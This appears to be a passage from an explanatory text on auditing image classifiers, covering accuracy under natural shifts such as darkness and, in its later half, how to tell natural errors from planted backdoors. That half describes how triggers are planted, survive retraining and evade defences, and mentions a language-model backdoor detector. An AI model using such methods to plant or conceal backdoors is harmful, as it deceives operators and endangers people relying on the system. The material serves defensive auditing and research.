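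Artificial corruptions are a less dependable guide to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues compared the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found that robustness to one often differed from robustness to the other. Of the remedies they examined, training on more data was the main one that helped across natural shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predicted natural robustness much better than others.

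Recent work gives more reasons not to rely on a single ranking. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varies the strength of each shift gradually, and its ranking of models by accuracy lost changed with both the kind of shift and its strength. The classifier that loses the least accuracy at dusk may therefore not lose the least at midnight. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the older test sets were designed to differ from ImageNet. A model trained on billions of web images may already have seen similar pictures, so a good score on those sets may reflect familiarity with the conditions more than an ability to handle new ones.

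For vision-language models, the ranking on one kind of error can be unrelated to the ranking on another. Mohammad and Younis asked 18 models whether particular objects were present in photographs. They ranked the models once by their errors on randomly chosen objects, and again by how often they reported an absent object that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

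They then predicted which model would do best on a new collection with a formula much like reweighting:

score = error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of misleading questions

Reliance is the extra error that a misleading scene causes. The method measures it by erasing an object from 100 photographs, leaving its usual surroundings in place, and comparing each model's answers with its answers about an unrelated absent object. In two collections where 80% of the questions were misleading, the model with the lowest score had an error rate of 18.8% on new images, compared with 30.4% for the model with the fewest errors on ordinary questions. The method brought no clear gain in a third collection, where nearly all models answered the misleading questions correctly. The score was also several times higher than the actual error rate there, so it is better suited to choosing a model than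 to forecasting its errors. An auditor could try the same approach with light, using the extra error on darkened images and the share of images that are dark in actual use, but the tests didn't cover darkness.

*OODBench* (2026) found that all ten vision-language models it tested did significantly worse on its hardest shifted images than on ordinary ones. It argues that larger models will not automatically solve this. The models tested include Llama 3.2 and Qwen2-VL, both from 2024, so the drop may be a different size in current models.

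### Watching the inputs

An operator can't label every image from a working camera, but can watch for changes in conditions without labels. The simplest method is to track light level, exposure time, the number of people in view and any other conditions that matter, and put the current share of images under each condition into the reweighting formula. The crowd count can be misleading if it comes from the detector under audit. If the detector misses half the people in the dark, it will undercount the crowd, and the monitor will show an easier mix of conditions just as errors increase. A beam counter at the entrance to the street, or a thermal camera, avoids this problem.

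Conditions that nobody thought to track require a more general test. The operator can train a small classifier to tell recent images from the original test images, as Cai and colleagues do. If this classifier does much better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, the inputs have changed. But it may only be detecting that the trees have lost their leaves, which might not affect the error rate. The test also doesn't show whether the labels still mean the same thing. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the images change but the rule for labelling them doesn't, from semantic shift, in which new kinds of object appear. Fog is a covariate shift, while the first delivery robot on the pavement is a semantic shift and may require a new category.

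Changes in a model's image embeddings can roughly indicate how much accuracy it has lost. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how much alterations such as blur and frost changed the embeddings of test images, and found that a simple linear fit to this change predicted accuracy on the altered images. Because the measure compares versions of the same picture, it suits an experiment better than a live camera, which has no clear version of a dark frame.

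### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods try to estimate the error rate itself. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a simple one called average thresholded confidence:

1. Run the classifier on labelled test images, then record its confidence in each answer and its overall error rate.
2. Choose a confidence limit so that the share of test images below it equals the error rate.
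3. Run the classifier on unlabelled images from use.
4. Take the share of these images below the same limit as the estimated error rate.

The street camera's classifier made 485 errors on 10,000 test images, so the auditor picks the confidence limit that 485 of those images fall below, say 0.62. If 2,600 of 10,000 images in December fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 26%, close to the true 26.5%. The images below the limit don't have to be the misclassified ones, as long as the number of images below it keeps matching the number of errors.

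This confidence limit is separate from the operating threshold. The method is designed for classifiers that give every image one label. A detector gives no confidence score for a person it fails to box, so auditors would have to adapt the method before using it to estimate misses.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on many collections. For one ImageNet network, its estimates differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 points on newly collected photographs and 4.9 points on artificially corrupted images. For satellite images from other years and regions, the difference was 2.7 points. The estimates were much less accurate when the test images showed types of object absent from training, such as new breeds of dog for a network that had learned "dog" from other breeds. Across four such collections, the average difference was between 7 and 18 points.

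In a second approach, the auditor trains two networks on the same data from different random starting points and uses the share of images on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own, FRAP. FRAP combines the classifier's answers with those of a general model such as CLIP and checks how well the classifier agrees with the combination. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

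| Method | All 18 comparisons | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two networks | 14.9 | 6.0 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 2.6 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 3.4 |

FRAP has the lowest average difference, but thresholded confidence was more accurate on the satellite images. Without labels, nobody can tell which method will suit a particular camera. An average difference of 6.5 points is large for a classifier whose normal error rate is 4.85%. The estimate might reveal a rise to 26.5%, but could easily miss a rise to 10%.

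### Confident mistakes in the dark

Thresholded confidence works only if the classifier becomes less confident as its errors increase. In a black frame, a classifier may detect no sign of a person and output "nobody" with a confidence of 0.95. The street camera's classifier is wrong on 2,500 of 5,000 night images. If its confidence is 0.95 on 2,400 of those errors, and only 400 of all 10,000 images fall below the confidence limit, the estimated error rate is 4%. The monitor would show a slight improvement since testing, although the true error rate is 26.5%.

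Disagreement fails in the same way if both networks answer "nobody", and FRAP can fail if CLIP misses the same people.

In general, no method can determine a classifier's accuracy on new images from the images and the classifier's answers alone. Suppose two cameras produce identical black frames, one above an empty street and the other above a street with a pedestrian in every frame. A classifier that always answers "nobody" is always right at the first camera and always wrong at the second, but any method that uses only the images and those answers must give the same estimate for both. Garg and colleagues proved that, without labels, accuracy on new images can be determined only if some assumption about the shift fixes how the images relate to the right answers.

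Models also make confident mistakes in practice. Mohammad and Younis pasted a sentence into photographs that denied a visible object was there. The models it misled had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean images. Choosing a model by confidence could then give an error rate more than 40 points above the best model's.

In *ODP-Bench*, the broadest test of such methods, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied ten of them to 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its scores ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on the corrupted versions of two standard sets of small images. None was effective on either of the two wildlife camera datasets, although thresholded confidence came close on one, with a correlation of 0.67.

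The methods did worst on subgroups affected by a spurious correlation. In a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people are women, and networks tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond. No method worked for that subgroup, and two had correlations below −0.8, so they tended to rank worse models higher.

Darkness alone doesn't always make these methods fail. Nine of the ten were effective on a dataset whose six settings include dim light, although the published figure is an average over all six. Yu and colleagues suggest that the methods work there because the images change more than the relation between images and labels. The results also concern ranking many models, which is easier than estimating how often one particular classifier fails at night.

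Jeon and colleagues found a similar limit for single cameras. BioCLIP 2's average confidence at a site was moderately correlated with its accuracy there, but many cameras didn't fit the pattern. An operator can reasonably investigate when confidence falls, but steady confidence is not evidence that the classifier still works.

### When to label, warn or switch off

If the condition is familiar and its error rate is well measured, the operator already knows enough to act. The street camera's overall error rate rises when more of its images are taken at night, but each night image already had a 40% chance of an error in June. The decision to use the classifier after dark should therefore depend on the night error rate, not the overall rate. The overall rate is more useful for planning, such as deciding how many staff must check the results in winter.

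The operator needs fresh labels when a condition is new or when there is reason to think an old error rate no longer applies, such as after the first snow, new street lamps, a software update or a sudden fall in confidence. If the original test had 500 night images, about 315 new ones would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 40% to 50%. A routine sample of 40 night images a week would take eight weeks to supply them, and most of the winter might be over by then, so a suspected change justifies a separate batch. The operator should choose these images at random within the condition, not by low confidence.

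A warning helps only if the person who receives it can take over. A rescue team that gets a low-light warning from its drone can search the hillside by eye or send people on foot. A driver at motorway speed may have only a second or two to react, so the warning has to come before the system starts to miss things, for example by using a weather report.

Whether to switch a system off depends on what replaces it and which errors have increased. An emergency brake that misses half the pedestrians at night still brakes for the other half, so switching it off could make the car more dangerous, unless it also brakes for no reason or drivers have come to rely on it. But if a face recognition camera starts to produce many false alerts in the rain, each alert may lead the police to stop an innocent person. The operator can switch the camera off until the rain ends and lose only some identifications.

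Retraining on recent images in response to any of these signals can make a classifier less accurate. Jeon and colleagues updated BioCLIP 2 at 20 cameras with all the labelled pictures collected so far, then tested it on the next period. Accuracy fell at every camera, and the average dropped from 75.8% to 53.2%. Two species typically made up about 71% of a camera's pictures, so the model had few examples of the others. A method that changed only a small part of the network and compensated for rare species raised the average to 82.2%, but accuracy still fell at five of the 20 cameras.

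The researchers also tested two rules for predicting whether an update would help in the next period, one based on confidence and the other on image features. Both did about as well as guessing. An operator should therefore keep the old classifier running alongside the new one, and replace it only if the new one makes fewer errors in each condition that matters on labelled images from a later month.

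## How natural errors differ from deliberately planted ones

The errors described so far came about by accident, but someone with access to a classifier's training can also plant one. A planted error of this kind, called a backdoor, makes the model give a chosen wrong output when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early demonstration with American road signs. Their network recognised ordinary signs almost as well as one trained without the backdoor, but it classified a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit sign.

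Buyers who pay someone else to train a network, or who download a finished one, usually check its accuracy on some test images. A network with a backdoor passes this check because the images don't contain the trigger that causes its planted errors. Most operators of street cameras also buy their software. When an auditor finds that the software fails in some circumstance, the operator may need to know whether the supplier made a poor product or somebody tampered with it.

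### Features that an auditor can observe

| Feature | Typical natural error | Typical planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Rare or misleading training examples, or too little information in the image | Someone altered the training data, the training or the finished model |
| Ordinary test data | Contain the error if they include the condition | Seldom contain the trigger |
| Effect of strengthening the condition | Errors increase gradually | Errors jump |
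| Wrong answers | Spread over several labels | Nearly all the same label |
| Separately trained models | Often share the error | Usually don't |
| Retraining on clean data | The error stays unless the new data cover the condition better | The error often disappears |

An auditor could tell a natural error from a planted one by its origin, but can rarely observe that origin. The best evidence is a record of who collected the data, who trained the model and whether anyone changed its file afterwards. The other features that distinguish the two kinds of error all have exceptions.

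Natural errors often get worse as the condition that causes them gets stronger. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that road-sign classifiers got steadily worse as the amount of snow in the picture increased. But a natural error can also produce the same wrong label repeatedly. *Style-Based Neural Architectures for Real-Time Weather Classification* (2026) describes networks that had to choose among four kinds of weather and mistook white gravel for snow. Similarly, nearly all of a person detector's errors in the dark are missed people. Planted errors don't always lead to a single label, since Gu and colleagues' definition includes triggers that cause any wrong answer.

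Comparing separately trained models helps to find either kind of error only if the models learned from different data. If someone adds altered pictures to a public collection, every model trained on it may acquire the same backdoor. Models trained on the same unaltered collection can likewise share a natural weakness.

How much of a backdoor survives retraining depends on how thorough the retraining is. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American network to recognise Swedish signs, the backdoor partly survived, and accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in the training data of CLIP models, removed the tenth of the data that looked most unusual in the model's embedding, and trained new models from scratch on the rest. For most kinds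 of trigger, the success rate (the share of images with the trigger that receive the planted label) fell below 1%. But retraining from scratch on trigger-free data with few night scenes would leave a weakness at night largely unchanged.

### A classifier that gets worse as the light falls

Suppose a street camera's classifier sorts objects into ten categories, and an auditor darkens 1,000 photographs in steps.

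| Light lost | Errors | Share of errors with the most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20% |
| 1 stop | 44 | 18% |
| 2 stops | 80 | 21% |
| 3 stops | 150 | 19% |
| 4 stops | 270 | 22% |
| 5 stops | 420 | 24% |

If the errors were spread evenly over nine wrong labels, each label would receive 11% of them. The most common wrong label receives about twice that share, still far from all the errors. The steady rise and the spread of errors across labels both suggest a natural error.

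To find the cause, the auditor can next photograph a motionless scene 16 times in dim light and average the frames. The averaged picture is as dark as a single frame but has only a quarter of the noise. If the errors mostly disappear, noise was causing them. If they remain, the classifier is probably reacting to the darkness itself because it learned from few dark images.

The steps in the table could miss a trigger that responds to a narrow range of brightness. The auditor can repeat the test in quarter stops and look for a level at which the wrong answers suddenly converge on one label. If the errors change smoothly with brightness, a brightness trigger is unlikely, but the classifier could still have a backdoor that responds to something else.

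### A classifier that changes its answer for a small pattern

In a second invented case, an operator notices that a road-sign classifier labeled two stop signs "speed limit 80", and that both signs had a small yellow sticker in the same corner. The auditor adds a picture of the sticker to 400 photographs of various signs. Errors rise from 8 to 390, and 388 of them are "speed limit 80".

The sticker might change the answer only because it hides part of the sign, so the auditor next tries other patches of the same size in the same place. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes such controls from a US intelligence programme on backdoor detection. On road-sign classifiers, small patches of random noise or of an unfamiliar sign almost never changed the answer in more than 10% of images, but plain black patches sometimes did.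 If black and grey stickers have little effect in the auditor's test but the yellow one changes almost every answer, the effect depends on the sticker's pattern and not just on its covering part of the sign.

The auditor can also move the sticker, shrink it and photograph it in different places. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) found that detectors' confidence in a trigger object stayed steady across ten different backgrounds, while their confidence in ordinary objects fluctuated. The auditor should then try the sticker on models trained on other data and, if the supplier allows it, search the training images for yellow squares.

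Even a dramatic result may leave the origin uncertain. Suppose a jump like this is 50 times as likely in a model with a backdoor as in an honest one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before the test × 50

If one model in 1,000 from such suppliers has a backdoor, the probability that this one does rises from 0.1% to about 5%. If the model came from an anonymous download site where one model in 20 has a backdoor, the probability rises from 5% to about 72%.

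The factor of 50 also depends on how the pattern was found. Here an operator happened to notice it on real signs. If a program had searched a huge number of patterns for one that worked, finding one would be much weaker evidence of a planted error, because such searches also succeed on models with no planted errors.

### Trigger-like patterns in ordinary models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models from public sites, including 40 image models, for patterns that work like planted triggers. They had no sign that anyone had tampered with the models, but they found 315 such patterns, with at least one in every model, and called them natural backdoors. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of 50,000 images to the same wrong label. The planted trigger they used for comparison covered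 4.6%.

Natural triggers mostly come from the training data. Tao and colleagues designed triggers on three models and tried them on models with different designs but the same training data. Most of the triggers still changed more than 70% of the answers. Repair methods meant for planted backdoors hardly affected them. One such method removes the parts of a network that ordinary images seldom activate, but natural triggers rely on features that ordinary images do activate. Training one model against freshly generated patch triggers worked better. It reduced the triggers' success rate from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two points.

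An optimised patch is artificial and unlikely to appear in the street by chance. These results therefore show what an attacker could do to a classifier with no planted errors, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

Reese and colleagues found a clearer difference between natural and planted triggers. They searched for small patches that would fool road-sign classifiers, some of which had planted backdoors. After excluding patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, they found none that succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. They conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack.

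The 80% figure is unlikely to be a general threshold, since the ImageNet patch easily exceeded it. The results may differ because the road-sign models had defences against altered images and the patches had to keep working through simulated rain and fog. An auditor who wants to use a trigger's strength as evidence should run the same search on several models without planted errors, built for the same task, to see how strong a pattern it finds in them.

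Accidents in web data can produce something even closer to a planted backdoor. Huang and colleagues looked for unusual entries in a collection of about three million captioned pictures and found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. They used a search program to recover a matching trigger from two models, their own and a public one trained on a larger collection. The recovered patterns had success rates of 92% and 99% when added to ImageNet photographs. An attacker would supply much the same kind of repeated pictures with one caption, although nobody seems to have intended harm here. The success rates alone don't prove that the cakes created the weakness, because Tao and colleagues' searches found strong patterns without any such repetition.

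### Ordinary objects and weather as triggers

A trigger can be an ordinary object. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two large photo collections for objects that often appear beside others, such as jeans in pictures of skateboards and guitars, and showed that these objects can serve as triggers. "Natural" in the title refers to the photographs, which nobody had edited. The researchers did plant the backdoors, by changing the labels, so their results don't show that normally trained models react to jeans in this way.

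Several of the features in the table are unreliable when the planted trigger is a common object, such as jeans. Many ordinary test images contain jeans, so an audit by subgroup could find that the classifier fails on skateboards ridden by people in jeans. The auditor might reasonably mistake this for a spurious correlation. The strongest clue to tampering would be in the training set, where many pictures of skateboards with jeans would have the same wrong label. An attacker who wanted to avoid discovery would have reason to choose a rarer object.

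Weather and light could also make planted errors hard to distinguish from natural ones. Tao and colleagues reviewed a planted attack that uses the colours of a sunrise as its trigger. A street camera with such a backdoor would fail at dawn, and its errors might increase gradually as the sky changed colour. An auditor could compare the classifier's results on real dawn pictures and on daytime pictures recoloured to match, and check whether the wrong answers share a label. Neither test would prove intent, because a network that nobody had tampered with might have learned a link between orange light and some category.

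Tao and colleagues also searched 20 models with no planted errors for a colour-and-style change with a similar effect, and the most effective changes they found altered about 90% of answers on average. An optimisation program produced these changes, as it did the patches, so they are not evidence that these models fail in ordinary conditions such as sunrise.

### The argument that planted and natural features look the same

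Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no one can tell planted features from natural ones without making assumptions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A backdoor works because a feature, the trigger, goes with a particular label in the training data.
2. Honest data contain such features too. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make another classifier answer "deer".
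3. An attacker can choose a feature that might have occurred anyway. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto training pictures of cats without changing any labels, and the trained network then tended to see cats wherever they added a hat.
4. An honest photographer with a fondness for cats in hats could have produced the same training set. A detection method that examines only the training set must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

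The fourth step is sound if the two training sets are identical. The hats in the experiment were computer-generated and pasted on, so a careful inspector might have noticed the editing, but Khaddaj and colleagues point out that better editing could hide it. The conclusion covers only evidence in the training data. An auditor who obtains the original photographs, or a log showing that 500 cat pictures were changed the night before training, can tell the two cases apart.

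Khaddaj and colleagues also identify the assumptions behind existing defences and how each can fail. Some defences assume that planted examples form a separate cluster in the embedding, but an attacker who knows this can prevent the clustering. Others assume that the trigger is small, so they can fail when it is something larger, such as a hat. A third kind assumes that planted examples don't help the model with ordinary images, but an altered picture with a correct label can help.

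Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average score on images with a feature after training on exactly k other images that have it. The score here measures how strongly the model favours the image's label in the dataset. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the improvement from one more example. A successful backdoor must have high strength at some k, because the model doesn't respond to the trigger without planted examples and responds reliably with all of them.

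They tested the assumption on eight backdoors planted in a dataset of small pictures, training 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data for each. In seven cases, estimated strength separated the planted pictures from the others almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, the AUC was 0.61 because so many pictures had the trigger that networks trained on half the data had already learned it fully, and one more example made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.99. Calculating these estimates requires knowing which pictures were planted. The practical search, which doesn't require this, had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. Removing the pictures it ranked highest still disabled all eight backdoors, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

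Filtering the training data to remove planted examples could harm a classifier that nobody has tampered with. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, because one extra picture of it helps the model a great deal. Crowds at night may be a similar case if the training set has only a few pictures of them. A filter that deletes the pictures with the strongest feature, or the most unusual tenth of the data, might delete the pictures the classifier needs to learn about that condition.

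### Replies and later work

A mathematical result supports the need for assumptions. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the number of possible inputs is very small. For an example of why, suppose clean images come at random from all K possible images and planted ones from a secret fraction β of them. Each planted image looks ordinary by itself, and only repeats would reveal the secret set. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only when the number of images approaches the square root of the size of that set. For a detector with error probability α, the bound is roughly

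N ≥ √(β × K × ln(1/2α))

where N is the size of the training set. For grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, K is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. With β at 1% and α at 5%, the detector would need about 10⁹⁴³ pictures.

The attacker in this example has far fewer constraints than a real one. Someone who wants to fool a street camera needs a pattern that can appear in front of it, so a secret list of images with nothing in common is useless to them. Pichler and colleagues themselves stress that detection can work in specific situations. An auditor can therefore reasonably assume that a trigger is something a person could carry, wear or stick on a sign, as long as the audit report states the assumption.

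They also observe that most studies of defences don't report how often the defences wrongly flag honest models. Reese and colleagues did look at this, and in nine rounds of their competition, between 4% and 14% of the honest models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In some rounds these models had more training against altered images than other honest models, or came disproportionately from one or two datasets, but no explanation held in every round.

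Backdoor detectors can raise false alarms when their assumptions don't hold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tested a detector that compares a language model's weights with those of clean models. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that in image classifiers, a category with very distinctive natural features can look like the target of a backdoor. Its proposed method suppresses those features before searching for a backdoor.

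*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports that natural triggers were less effective than planted ones in models that analyse computer code. Inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with normal inputs in the model's internal representation, while inputs with planted triggers shifted much further. Looking for the same separation in an image classifier might help an auditor tell planted errors from natural ones, but an attacker who expects the test can try to avoid it.

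Other researchers set aside whether an error arose naturally or was planted. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) treats both backdoors and spurious correlations as faults to repair. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that few studies have approached backdoors as spurious correlations, and suggests that methods developed for one could help with the other.

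### Why each kind of search misses the other kind of error

A typical backdoor search looks for a small change that sends many images to one label. It is unlikely to find errors caused by darkness, which changes every pixel and often leads to many different labels. It is also unlikely to find errors caused by crowding, because a program can't stamp an arrangement of people onto a picture, and because crowding usually makes a classifier miss a person rather than assign a new label. Even for patterns that resemble triggers, the results depend on how broad the search is. The best existing scanner that Tao and colleagues tried found 65 natural backdoors, all patches, while their own broader search found 315. Suppressing natural features makes a backdoor search more accurate but even less likely to find a natural weakness. So a clean result from any of these programs is not evidence that a classifier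 works at night.

Subgroup tests have the opposite blind spot, because they need test images that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a sticker that appears on one sign in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 signs has less than a 10% chance of including it. Even if it did, the one error would be lost among hundreds of others, and a subgroup discovery program can't form a group from a single image. Labelling more conditions doesn't help unless somebody thinks to label the sticker.

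An auditor can estimate how often a classifier will make errors at night from the share of images taken at night and the error rate on them. This method doesn't work for a planted backdoor, because whoever knows the trigger decides when it appears. A backdoor that never showed up in a year of testing could cause an error every time someone uses the trigger the next day.

Natural weaknesses can also be exploited deliberately. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of satellite photographs that has learned to associate playing fields with schools, so that a military base could disguise itself by building a playing field. They also tested a real satellite classifier and found that its error rate on military facilities was significantly different for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They picked this window as the most extreme of many, but the difference was more than 14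 standard errors, far too large for chance. The hour may not be the cause, since pictures taken then may come from particular places. Someone who wanted to avoid recognition could still use such a pattern without tampering with the model.

A pedestrian whom a car fails to detect is in the same danger whether the cause was a dark street or a planted pattern, so an operator can decide whether to restrict or switch off a classifier before learning the error's origin. If someone planted the error, then besides repairing it, the operator has to find out who had access, preserve the model and its records as evidence, and check every other model from the same source.
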